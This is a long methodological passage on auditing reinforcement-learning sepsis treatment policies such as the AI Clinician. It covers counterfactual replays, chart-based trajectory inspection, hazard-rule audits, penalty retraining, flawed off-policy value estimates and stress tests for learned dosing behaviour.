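A transition model gives probabilities for future patients. It might predict that 70% of patients with low blood pressure will have normal pressure four hours after a vasopressor. Suppose a patient did not receive the drug and still had low pressure four hours later. We cannot assume the drug would have had a 70% chance of working for this patient, because the failure to recover is evidence that the patient may be harder to treat than most.

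A structural causal model can use this evidence. It calculates the next state with a fixed function:

$$S_{t+1}=f(S_t,A_t,U_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the patient's state, $A_t$ is the treatment, and $U_t$ is a noise term for everything else that affects what happens next. Together, these three values fully determine what happens next. To replay a stay, a program works out which noise values fit what happened to the patient, replaces the clinicians' treatment with the policy's, and runs the function again with the same noise.

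The replay reproduces the record exactly wherever the policy gives the same treatment in the same state as the clinicians did. In Oberst and Sontag's experiment, all five replays of the patient with low glucose match the recorded stay until step 2, when the treatments first differ.

### One set of probabilities, several counterfactuals

Data can reveal the transition probabilities but not the function $f$. Oberst and Sontag show this with an example that has four possible outcomes. The probabilities below are theirs, but the clinical labels are invented.

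| Outcome | Treatment given | Alternative treatment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| 2. Low blood pressure | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 3. Normal pressure, still on the ward | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| 4. Discharge | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

Suppose a patient ended up with low blood pressure, and a reviewer wants to know what would have happened under the alternative treatment. One possible function maps a noise value between 0 and 1 to an outcome by dividing that range into four intervals, whose lengths equal the outcomes' probabilities. With the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, low pressure covers 0.25 to 0.50 under the treatment given, so the patient's noise value must lie in that interval. Under the alternative, death has no interval, low pressure covers 0 to 0.25, and normal pressure covers 0.25 to 0.50, so the same noise value leads to normal pressure.

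Swapping the last two outcomes changes the answer. Low pressure still covers 0.25 to 0.50 under the treatment given, but discharge covers 0.25 to 0.75 under the alternative, so according to this function the patient would have gone home.

Both functions reproduce every probability in the table, so no dataset can show which is right. Even a randomised trial, which can remove hidden confounding from the probabilities, cannot show what happens to the same patient at the same moment under both treatments.

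The first function does give an odd answer. The alternative makes normal pressure less likely and leaves the probability of low pressure unchanged, yet the patient moves from low pressure to normal. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes this. If outcome $i$ occurred, the replay may end in a different outcome $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

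where $p$ is the probability under the treatment given and $p'$ the probability under the alternative. These are the ratios in the last column of the table. Only discharge has a higher ratio than low pressure, so the patient either still has low pressure or goes home.

With only two treatments and two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, a standard assumption in epidemiology that a treatment which helps on average never makes an individual worse. This is a strong assumption for drugs with serious side effects.

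### The Gumbel-max procedure

Stability leaves two outcomes possible for this patient but does not give their probabilities. To get them, Oberst and Sontag chose a particular function, the Gumbel-max structural causal model. It gives every outcome a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number $g_j$, and the outcome with the highest score occurs:

$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_j\{\log P(j\mid S_t,A_t)+g_j\}$$

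The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution. A program can generate each number by drawing $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and calculating $g=-\log(-\log u)$, so $u=0.80$ gives $g=1.5$. With this distribution, each outcome is selected with exactly its assigned probability, so the method works with any table of transition probabilities.

For the patient with low pressure, the procedure has four steps:

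1. Draw a random number for each outcome.
2. Add these numbers to the log probabilities under the treatment given. If low pressure does not have the highest score, discard the draw, because it contradicts the record.
3. Add the same random numbers to the log probabilities under the alternative.
4. Take the outcome with the highest new score as the result of the replay.

The table shows one draw.

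| Outcome | Random number | Score, treatment given | Score, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.20 | −1.19 | impossible |
| Low pressure | 1.50 | **0.11** | 0.11 |
| Normal pressure | 0.40 | −0.80 | −0.99 |
| Discharge | 1.00 | −0.61 | **0.31** |

Low pressure has the highest score under the treatment given, so the draw matches the record. Under the alternative treatment, discharge has the highest score. If the random number for discharge had been 0.30, its new score would have been −0.39 and the patient would still have had low pressure. Normal pressure can never be the outcome of this replay, because its score falls while the score for low pressure stays the same.

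Over many draws, the patient still has low pressure in 77% of replays and goes home in 23%. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, by Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), contains a formula that gives these figures without sampling. For every other outcome, it compares that outcome's probability with the probability of low pressure under each treatment and keeps the larger ratio. These ratios are 1 for death, 1.2 for normal pressure and 2 for discharge. The probability that low pressure wins under both treatments is then

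$$\frac{1}{1+1+1.2+2}=0.192,$$

and dividing by the 25% chance of low pressure under the treatment given yields 77%.

A new patient would have a 50% chance of discharge under the alternative, compared with 23% for this one. The difference comes entirely from the recorded outcome and the choice of $f$. To replay a whole stay, the program repeats the procedure at every time step, starting from the state the replay has reached.

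### Splitting the average gain

Replays make it possible to divide a policy's estimated advantage among the recorded patients. If $R_n$ is the recorded reward of patient $n$ and $\bar R_n$ is the average reward in that patient's replays, then

$$\hat V(\pi_e)-\hat V(\pi_b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\bar R_n-R_n\right).$$

In a hypothetical ward of four patients, discharge scores +1 and death scores −1. The first patient died but is discharged in every replay, a gain of 2. The second was discharged but dies in two of five replays, an average loss of 0.8. The other two patients' outcomes don't change. A reviewer who saw only the average gain of 0.3 would not know that the policy may have saved one patient and endangered another.

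Oberst and Sontag replayed each of their 1,000 simulated stays five times and took the most common result. The record and the replay can each end in death, discharge or neither, so the stays fall into nine possible groups. They focused on the 10% of patients who died but whom the policy would most likely have saved, according to the model.

Each patient in this group adds up to 2 points, so together they account for about 0.2 of the average gain. In the repeated experiments, the model-based estimate exceeded the clinicians' score by 0.5. Much of the rest probably came from patients the model discharged who were still on the ward when the record ended.

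These patients, including the one with low glucose, are a sensible place to start a review because the model makes a specific and surprising prediction about each of them. A clinician can ask how stopping all treatment could have saved the patient with low glucose, which an average score would not prompt them to ask.

### Replays are as optimistic as the model

The average outcome of the replays must match the model-based estimate if there are enough patients, because both use the same transition probabilities. In the simulated ward, the replays were as misleading as that estimate, so a good average outcome in the replays is not evidence that the policy is safe.

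Inferring the noise does not recover the missing variable either. Once the researchers delete glucose, its effects become part of the noise $U_t$. But the method assumes that the noise is unrelated to the clinicians' choice of treatment and independent across steps. Low glucose violates both assumptions, because clinicians responded to it and it can last for several steps.

The flaw became visible only when Oberst and Sontag plotted the recorded glucose readings next to the replays. A reviewer with only heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen would have seen three normal signs, a decision to stop treatment and a quick discharge, which looks like good care. In a hospital, the equivalent is to read the full chart, including information the researchers never gave the algorithm.

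Oberst and Sontag had removed glucose themselves, so they knew where to look. Their example shows that the necessary evidence can be found next to a flagged stay. It does not test whether a clinician who did not know about the deletion and had 100 flagged charts to read would notice the problem.

### How much depends on the choice of causal model

Every causal model that fits the transition probabilities gives the same average value for a policy. The models can differ in which patients they predict would do better or worse under that policy, so the choice of $f$ can change which charts a reviewer reads.

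Oberst and Sontag left open whether Gumbel-max was the only general method that satisfied stability. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, showed that it is not. They imagined a court case about a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. The court wants to know the probability that she would have survived with the scans. Haugh and Singal calculated the highest and lowest probabilities that any compatible causal model could give, instead of choosing one model.

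How much a replay depends on the causal model can vary a great deal between patients. For a woman with undiagnosed cancer, every model gave an estimate above 85%. The estimates spanned about 10 percentage points, or about 5 if the models had to satisfy stability. Stable models still disagreed, so Gumbel-max is only one of several stable models that could be used. For a second woman, whose cancer doctors had found and treated shortly before she died, the range started near zero and was wide unless further assumptions narrowed it.

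Haugh and Singal also found that stability can allow implausible answers. In their example, an untreated patient has a 20% chance of a bad outcome, 30% of a middling one and 50% of the best one. With treatment, the chances are 20%, 20% and 60%. If an untreated patient had the middling outcome, stability allows the possibility that treatment would have led to the bad one, because treatment lowers the chance of the middling outcome but not of the bad one. Stability allows this even if doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone.

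*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas for the range of answers at each step of a stay. It adds an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity, which means that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the replay, and that an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. The table applies these assumptions to the patient with low pressure in the four-outcome example.

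| Result of the replay | Any compatible model | With stability | With both assumptions | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 0–100% | 0–100% | 50–100% | 77% |
| Normal pressure | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Discharge | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–50% | 23% |

Gumbel-max gives a 23% chance of discharge, but counterfactual stability alone would allow any figure from 0 to 100%. The 23% comes from choosing a Gumbel distribution, and there is no medical reason for that choice.

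Lally and colleagues then tested how much this matters in the sepsis simulator. For 100 recorded stays, they used Gumbel-max to find a better course of treatment and compared it with one of their own, chosen to do well under every compatible model. In the least favourable model, their own policies averaged 1,660 on the study's reward scale and the Gumbel-max policies averaged −85. Their method optimises this worst case, so an advantage is expected, but the gap is large. Average results were less one-sided. For one stay that ended very badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

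Those experiments used the simulator's true transition probabilities, which a hospital does not have. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also accounts for the uncertainty in estimating them. It looks for the smallest number of decisions that would have to change for a recorded case to reach a given result, even in the worst case. Gumbel-max often gave too small a number, particularly in a grid game and an aircraft-navigation task. In a chart review, this error could lead a team to blame a death on one dose when changing that dose would not reliably have prevented it. The main comparisons used 100,000 simulated sequences, far more than most hospitals have for sepsis. The direct test of robustness against Gumbel-max did not include the sepsis simulator because the calculation took too long.

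A replay can also gradually lose its connection with the patient. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) explains when this happens with Gumbel-max. If the recorded patient deteriorates while the replayed patient improves, the two may eventually have no possible next states in common. The record then provides no information about the replayed patient's next step, and the replay becomes an ordinary simulation. A reviewer may read the final days of such a replay as a prediction about this patient, when those days describe a typical patient in the same state. Kazemi and colleagues propose limiting replays to treatments that preserve some overlap with the record, though this restriction limits how good the replayed treatment can be.

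Lorberbom and colleagues suggest choosing the causal model for a practical purpose. They trained models to reduce the variance of estimated treatment differences, and these models did better than Gumbel-max on single time steps from the sepsis simulator. Lower variance saves computation but does not make a model more likely to be true, and they acknowledge that no experiment could confirm or reject the choice of model.

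Comparing which patients stand out under several causal models is a useful check on the choice of $f$, but it does not address missing variables. The compatible models all use the same transition probabilities, or the same range of them, estimated from the recorded state. If omitting glucose has made those probabilities too favourable, every model will have the same error.

### Inspecting the AI Clinician's predictions

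Ji and colleagues used a simpler method, trajectory inspection, on real records. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code, using 20,090 admissions from the same Boston database. They ran the learned policy in the learned model five times from a recorded patient's state, for up to 20 steps each time, and compared these simulations with the patient's measurements, treatments and full clinical notes. The method requires no causal model beyond the transition probabilities because it does not estimate how this particular patient would have responded.

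Ji and colleagues used two rules to choose patients. One selects surprisingly aggressive treatment, where the policy recommends much more than clinicians usually gave and clinicians chose the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. Fifteen states met the 1% limit. They chose one in which most measurements were normal but the white blood cell count was slightly raised. Clinicians most often gave these patients 30 mL of fluid over four hours, barely enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a substantial dose of vasopressor.

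The other rule selects patients whose simulated outcomes are surprisingly good. For each starting state, Ji and colleagues compared the average reward in the simulations with the average reward patients actually received. They chose a state with one of the largest differences, then a patient from it who had died within 90 days but survived in all five simulations.

### Two patients and their charts

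The patient with the aggressive recommendation had just had coronary bypass surgery. By the time the simulations began, 20 hours into her stay, clinicians had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors. They later used diuretics to remove excess fluid, and she went home in good condition five days after the operation. The policy would have restarted both treatments at higher doses. An X-ray report had already mentioned signs of fluid in her lungs, so more fluid could have harmed her.

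Her simulations also made no medical sense. In two of the five, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. Clinicians would normally reduce the drug gradually and watch the patient before discharge. Her simulated blood pressure barely changed at the next step, although a vasopressor takes effect within half an hour.

The second patient had collapsed, and doctors found a large amount of fluid around his right lung and a mass in the lung. A chest tube drained more than a litre of fluid, and he improved quickly. The mass was stage IIIA lung cancer. The patient, his family and his clinicians eventually decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards.

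The policy recommended limited fluids and vasopressor, and the model predicted that the patient would survive. Two of the five simulated stays ended after four hours. But the patient actually died of lung damage from cancer and pneumonia, which adjusting these two treatments could not have cured.

The state contained neither the operation nor the cancer. The published AI Clinician used 48 variables, but the public code left out one of them, the Elixhauser index, which summarises a patient's other diseases. Even a specific variable for cancer would have helped only after the diagnosis, which came during the stay.

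The decision to stop aggressive treatment was missing too. The AI Clinician's rule for excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn covered only deaths within 24 hours of the end of the record, and this man was moved to comfort care 12 days after his record ended.

### From two charts to the whole dataset

Ji and colleagues used two patients to decide what to check in the rest of the data, and those checks produced their strongest evidence. Two patients are too few to show how common a problem is.

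They first investigated why so many simulated stays ended early. The AI Clinician's records cover at most 20 time steps. When a real stay was longer, the data preparation cut it off and recorded the patient's 90-day outcome as though the stay had ended there. The model does not track elapsed time, so it cannot learn that these endings happen only at step 20.

Suppose that 100 patients remain in the same state for 20 steps and their records all stop there. That gives 100 endings in 2,000 steps, so the model estimates a 5% chance that a stay ends at each step. In simulations, 62% of stays end before step 20, although none did in the data.

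To check that the model was at fault, Ji and colleagues simulated the clinicians' own policy in it. This should have reproduced the recorded lengths of stay, but short stays were again too common. They point out that comparing average lengths, as an earlier check of the AI Clinician did, can miss this fault.

Next they looked at the high vasopressor doses. In the surgical patient's state, clinicians had given the recommended treatment in only 6 cases, and all 6 patients survived. They had given the usual treatment in 161 cases, and 148 of those patients survived. The model rated the recommended treatment higher because its survival rate was 100%, against 92% for the usual treatment. But even if the true survival rate were 92% for both, six patients in a row would survive about 60% of the time, so the six cases are almost no evidence that the recommended treatment is better. The AI Clinician's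 safeguard removed only treatments with fewer than five cases, so it did not exclude this one.

The same pattern was common. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which clinicians had been least likely to choose the recommended treatment. These states covered 26.2% of the recorded transitions. On average, each state had 6.4 cases of the recommended treatment and 154.5 of the most common one. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, yet the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them, often at a large dose. Small samples may therefore explain part of the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors.

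Finally, they counted how many patients left intensive care while on a vasopressor. Of the simulated stays in which the patient survived to discharge, 52.8% ended with the patient still receiving the drug, compared with 4.9% in the training data.

Some of those recorded cases are probably artefacts. The data give the highest dose in each four-hour interval, so a patient who needed the drug only at the start of the last interval appears to have left while receiving it. Cutting off long stays also creates false discharges. Among survivors whose records were cut off, 10.3% were on a vasopressor at the end. That is far below the simulated 52.8%, so these artefacts alone cannot explain the simulated result. Part of the gap may come from the policy, which recommends vasopressors in many states where clinicians usually give none.

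Ji and colleagues attributed these patterns to data preparation and small samples. They suggest adding facts such as surgery and cancer to the state, but did not retrain the policy with them. For the surgical patient, a new variable might not have been enough, since dividing the six cases into smaller groups would make the estimate even less reliable. The study does not show that a policy revised after such a review would be safer.

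### What each method would miss

| | Counterfactual replay | Trajectory inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The transition model and an untestable causal model | The transition model |
| Type of patient model | Discrete states, for Gumbel-max | Any model that can simulate patients |
| Evidence so far | Simulated sepsis patients | Real sepsis records |
| Role of the recorded outcome | Changes the prediction for that patient | Compared with the prediction afterwards |

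The extra assumption in a replay keeps the policy from getting credit for chance differences in outcome. Suppose 20% of patients in some state die whatever treatment they receive, and the policy would treat them exactly as the clinicians did. A replay of a patient who died will always end in death. But the patient will survive in 80% of new simulations from the same starting state, so the policy may appear to have saved a patient whose treatment it would not have changed.

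Ji and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over all patients with the same starting state, but this can hide an unusual patient. If most patients who start with normal visible signs do well, one death that involved low glucose may not make that starting state stand out. A replay would be more likely to select the patient who died.

Trajectory inspection is easier to apply than counterfactual replay. A team needs only the transition model and a policy, and the method works with neural networks as well as tables of counts. Replay takes more programming and sometimes more computation. In 2025, Lally and colleagues took an average of 49 minutes to build a full counterfactual model of a stay in the sepsis simulator with Gumbel-max, and 11 minutes with their own formulas. Replaying one policy a few times takes much less time.

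Clinicians' time is likely to be the main resource both methods require. If replays flagged 10% of a cohort the size of Ji and colleagues', reviewers would have about 2,000 charts to read. Ji and colleagues presented only two charts, chosen from a longer list of unusual states, and a different choice might have led to different findings.

Neither method is well suited to finding a policy that stops treatment too early. The rule for surprising treatments flags only excessive treatment. Reversing it to flag states where the policy gives much less treatment than clinicians did would still miss the low-glucose case. Clinicians usually stopped treatment in patients with the same visible signs, so the policy's recommendation to stop does not look unusual.

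Replays can also miss patients whom the policy might kill. For example, a patient with low glucose may have survived because clinicians continued treatment. If the model predicts that this patient would also have gone home under the learned policy, the replay shows no change and nobody reviews the chart. Selecting patients by predicted gain favours those who died under the clinicians' care and overlooks those whom the clinicians saved.

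A team can partly avoid this by ignoring the predicted outcomes and reviewing a random sample of patients whose treatment clinicians continued but the policy would have stopped. The charts may not always explain the disagreement, since clinicians don't record everything they notice, but a glucose reading would normally be there. In the invented ward from the theory section, 68% of the patients whose treatment clinicians continued had low glucose, so a reviewer who opened ten of their charts would find low glucose, the missing variable, in about seven.

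## Safety rules and stress tests

In a safety audit, clinicians describe a situation in which a particular treatment decision would plainly be harmful, and a program counts how often the policy recommends that decision in that situation across the dataset. Chart review, by contrast, depends on someone noticing what is wrong with one patient's care. A stress test worsens a recorded patient's measurements and checks whether the recommended dose changes in the right direction.

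### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, audited the system in this way in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). Two members of the team wrote in a University of York blog post, *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), that the original system had no hard-coded rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions.

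Expert clinicians defined four hazards, which cover giving too little or too much of each drug. Two of the hazards use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. In the table, pressures are in mmHg, and counts are time points out of the 984,269 in MIMIC-III.

| | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Time points at risk | Clinicians' hazardous decisions |
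|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

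The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. In C the difference was not statistically significant. Medicine has no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison at a range of thresholds. Their significance test assumes that decisions are independent, but a patient whose pressure stays low for ten steps contributes ten similar decisions, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

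Two patients from earlier studies show what such rules can catch and what they can miss. For the patient described by Jeter and colleagues, rule A would have flagged the policy's recommendation of no treatment whenever the MAP was near 50, but not when it was 60. For the surgical patient whom Ji and colleagues reviewed, the AI Clinician recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours, even though an X-ray had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. Rule D would not have flagged this dose, because 212 mL an hour is below its limit. Festor and colleagues say that a fully developed system should also cover hazards such as fluid in the lungs and heart failure.

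### Why clinicians left low blood pressure untreated

In scenario A, clinicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid in 53.7% of cases. The University of York post calls the chosen scenarios "unquestionably dangerous". Clinicians at a major teaching hospital are unlikely to do something unquestionably dangerous more often than not, so many of them probably had a reason that wasn't recorded in the data.

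Festor and colleagues looked for such reasons by training a model to predict, from the recorded variables, when clinicians would make a hazardous decision. In scenario A, these decisions were more common in patients with low SOFA scores, low lactate and no sedation. Clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

The team tried to exclude patients whose treatment clinicians had limited or withdrawn, but expects that some dying patients remained. Those patients would inflate the count of unsafe decisions and teach the policy to withhold treatment. They probably account for a minority of the cases in scenario A, since dying patients would tend to have high SOFA scores and high lactate. Scenario B can also include sound decisions. For example, after some brain haemorrhages, clinicians raise blood pressure above normal to keep blood flowing through narrowed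 vessels.

The clinicians' count therefore includes both mistakes and justified exceptions, and a policy with a lower count may be avoiding the mistakes or overriding the exceptions. The rules are still a fair test of the policy, because it chooses actions from its state alone, while a clinician who leaves a MAP of 50 untreated may know something that is missing from the record.

### Retraining with a penalty

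Festor and colleagues then changed the reward by subtracting 30 points each time a clinician in the training data had made one of the hazardous decisions. They found this figure by trial and error. They then retrained the policy and counted again.

| Policy | Hazardous decisions | Share of all time points | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
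| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

(The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489. Either some decisions fall under two scenarios or one of the figures is wrong.)

The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original policy, a small improvement for a penalty aimed at these decisions. This may be because the retrained model still grouped patients into a few hundred states. If 10% of the untreated patients in one such state had a MAP below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment there would be only 3 points. With survival scored as +100 and death as −100, a difference of 1.5 percentage points in apparent mortality would offset that penalty.

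A hard rule would instead check each recommendation before a clinician received it and block any that met the definition of a hazard, which would bring the count of hazardous recommendations to zero. Someone would then have to decide what the system should recommend in place of the blocked ones.

Even a count of zero would not guarantee adequate treatment, because any dose of vasopressor satisfies rule A. The lowest dose category in the 2018 AI Clinician study starts at 0.001 µg/kg/min, far too little for a patient with a MAP of 50. The retrained policy recommended more low-dose vasopressor. Festor and colleagues think this may be a response to untreated low pressure. They may be right, but the count would fall just as much if the doses were too small to help.

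They also measured the improvement on the training data, using the same four rules as for the penalties. A more demanding test would leave one hazard out of the penalties, then count it in new patients.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used a penalty against a different hazard, sudden changes in vasopressor dose. The body clears the vasopressor noradrenaline within minutes, so stopping a high dose abruptly can make blood pressure collapse. Jia and colleagues trained a neural network using Raghu and colleagues' method and looked for jumps between no vasopressor and the highest dose category. Among 2,160 test patients, 57 (2.6%) had such a jump under the clinicians' treatment and 756 (35%) under the learned policy.

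Jia and colleagues then added the latest change in dose to the state and penalised large jumps during training, which reduced the number to 170 patients (7.9%). They did not test the two modifications separately, so either may account for most of the reduction. Off-policy evaluation scored the original, more dangerous policy highest, with an estimated value of 10.9, compared with 8.07 for the safer version and 7.16 for the clinicians.

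### A value of 99.5 out of 100

Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining made the AI Clinician safer without harming its performance. Their evidence on performance is the estimated values in the table, which are not believable as forecasts of survival.

If survival still scored +100 and death −100, as in the 2018 study, a policy with mortality $m$ would have a value of $100(1-2m)$ without discounting. A value of 99.5 would then mean that one patient in 400 dies. With the original discount of 0.99 per step, a policy under which every patient survived a 14-step stay would have a value of about 87, so neither 99.5 nor 90 would be possible.

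The clinicians' value of 0 is just as odd, since it corresponds to 50% mortality. In the 2018 study, 18.9% of the MIMIC-III patients died within 90 days, which gives a value of about 62 before discounting and 54 after discounting. The clinicians' value should be simple to calculate, because it is the average outcome in the records. Either the reward scale had changed or something was wrong with the evaluation. Either way, the 99.5-point gap between the policy and the clinicians is not evidence that patients would benefit from the policy.

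Another warning sign is that the interquartile range for the original policy runs from 99.5 to 99.5 over 2,000 bootstrap samples. This can happen when a few survivors have nearly all the weight, because most resamples then produce the same estimate. Komorowski and colleagues had already acknowledged in their reply to Jeter and colleagues that bootstrap intervals for weighted importance sampling may be biased.

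Recent work still has this problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients for its main policy, with a single patient carrying two-thirds of the weight. One comparison policy received a value of 1.136 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Even a network trained only to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46.

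The values of 90 and 99.5 are also not comparable with each other because, as Festor and colleagues point out, the penalties lower the retrained policy's value by construction. Counting hazards avoids all these difficulties, since it requires only the policy's recommendations and the recorded measurements, but it cannot show whether patients would live longer.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) left out off-policy evaluation, partly because it can give a high score to a policy of never treating critical patients. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from such patients, and the only exception the paper mentions is when a family decides to end extraordinary measures.

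### Comfort care as a hidden variable

That exception is common among patients who die. Ramazzotti, Clardy and colleagues (2018), in *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death*, studied 6,436 patients in MIMIC-III who died within 30 days of entering intensive care. Fewer than 1% died after a failed resuscitation attempt, which suggests to the researchers that most deaths followed a decision to end curative treatment. Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, studied 1,259 later deaths at the same Boston hospital. About 70% of the patients had an order for comfort measures only, which means treating pain and distress without trying to prolong life. Neither study was limited to sepsis.

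At the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026, Ren and Liao presented work on policies that copy this withdrawal of treatment, a fault they call "toxic mimicry". For example, suppose 200 patients have the same very high lactate. Clinicians give 120 of them a vasopressor dose of 0.5 and stop the drug in the other 80, who are receiving comfort care. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average dose, 0.3, so it would recommend 0.3 for a patient who wants full treatment and needs 0.5.

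A model with access to earlier doses may also err by continuing a dose reduction, whether clinicians had begun withdrawing treatment or the dose fell for some other reason, such as a brief recovery. However, a policy needs the last dose as an input to avoid the sudden jumps that Jia and colleagues found. Removing earlier doses from the state, as Ren and Liao did in their own model, guards against continuing such reductions but may make sudden jumps more likely.

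An algorithm that learns from rewards may err in the opposite direction. If the 80 patients die soon after the drug is stopped, stopping it will look deadly in the records, and policy iteration will favour continuing it. Comfort care can therefore explain why a model that imitates clinicians withholds vasopressors, but it is a poor explanation when a policy learned from rewards does the same.

Some safety measures would give a high score to a policy that copied clinicians' decisions to withdraw treatment. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) assesses a sepsis policy partly by how often it agrees with clinicians on extreme actions, including giving no treatment. In the last few steps of a stay, the new policy matched clinicians in 86.4% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a standard method. Wanjari interprets high agreement in patients who died as a sign that the policy detected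 a crisis. But clinicians also withdraw treatment in those last steps, so a policy that copied every withdrawal would often agree with them too.

Researchers could test the comfort-care explanation more directly than they have. Ren and Liao describe the historical data as having no labels for the goal of care, and the dataset they prepared has none. However, *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) identified MIMIC-III patients receiving comfort measures only and excluded them, and Ramazzotti and colleagues extracted do-not-resuscitate orders from the same database. These labels may be incomplete, but a team could remove the labelled patients, retrain the model and see whether it still reduces treatment as lactate rises.

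The label needs a time stamp. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* found a documented code status, the record of which treatments a patient should receive, within 24 hours in 96.1% of 136,236 American admissions. At that point, just 0.6% were for comfort measures only, and those patients accounted for 651 of the 12,061 deaths. A variable recorded on the first day would miss most patients who move to comfort care later. In the Boston study, the median time from a do-not-resuscitate order to death was between 8 and 12 hours (two to three of the usual four-hour steps), depending on the patient's recorded race.

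Comfort orders also don't always end treatment. In that study, 52% of the patients were on a vasopressor when they died, so at least a fifth had both a vasopressor and a comfort order.

Ren and Liao worry that a policy that learns to copy withdrawal of treatment would harm disadvantaged groups most, if those groups move to comfort care more often. In Siddiqui and colleagues' data, the comfort order was more common among White patients (74%) than Black patients (66%), but the difference was not significant after adjustment for age and severity. The pattern may differ elsewhere. Ren and Liao cite a review in which 0% to 84% of intensive-care deaths followed withdrawal of treatment, so a policy may learn one hospital's customs and apply them in another.

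### Changing one measurement at a time

Ren and Liao's stress tests look for this fault without using labels. In the lactate test described earlier, they replaced the lactate reading in all six time steps of each patient's record with the same fixed level $\ell$, then averaged the size of the recommended treatment over all test patients:

$$\bar A(\ell)=\text{average of }\sqrt{F^2+V^2}$$

Here $F$ is the recommended fluid dose and $V$ the vasopressor dose. They repeated this for 15 lactate levels, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above it, and calculated the rank correlation between lactate and treatment. The correlation was −0.67 for the Decision Transformer and +1.00 for their own model.

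According to the paper's abstract, the Decision Transformer reduces vasopressors as lactate rises, but the lactate test combines the two drugs into one measure. If the recommendation changed from $F=2$, $V=0.5$ to $F=1$, $V=1$, the combined measure would fall by 31% even though the vasopressor dose doubled. The blood-pressure test gives better evidence about vasopressors because it measured them alone. In that test, the Decision Transformer recommended a lower dose for more severe shock in MIMIC-IV.

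A perfect rank correlation also doesn't show that the dose changed much, because it measures only the order of the results. It would be +1.00 even if the dose rose by only 0.1% at each level. The lowest lactate levels in the test may not correspond to real patients. Most patients have fairly low lactate and a few have very high values, so two standard deviations below the mean could be less than zero unless the researchers transformed the data first.

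The two models were also trained differently, which could affect the result. In the imitation part of their own model's training, Ren and Liao gave 21 times the usual weight to steps in which clinicians had given a non-negligible dose. They trained each model from five random starting points, but the lactate and blood-pressure results come only from each model's run with the lowest prediction error. They acknowledge that the variation between runs needs study.

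How much a dose should rise in these tests is partly a matter of medical judgement. Clinicians set vasopressor doses mainly by blood pressure, which the lactate test leaves unchanged. Lactate can also rise because the liver is failing to clear it. A policy that gave somewhat more treatment at high lactate would be reasonable, and one that gave the same amount might be too. A clear fall in dose is harder to defend, so the test is more useful for finding suspicious policies than for certifying safe ones. Ren and Liao similarly call their audits a necessary screen that cannot show that a policy improves outcomes.

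Ren and Liao also added random noise to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and measured how much the recommendations changed. They treat creatinine as irrelevant to blood-pressure support, so the dose should hardly change. Over five runs, the average change was 0.060 for the Decision Transformer and 0.032 for their own model. Their assumption is debatable for a policy that also chooses fluids, since failing kidneys cannot easily remove excess fluid.

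### Low glucose under both kinds of test

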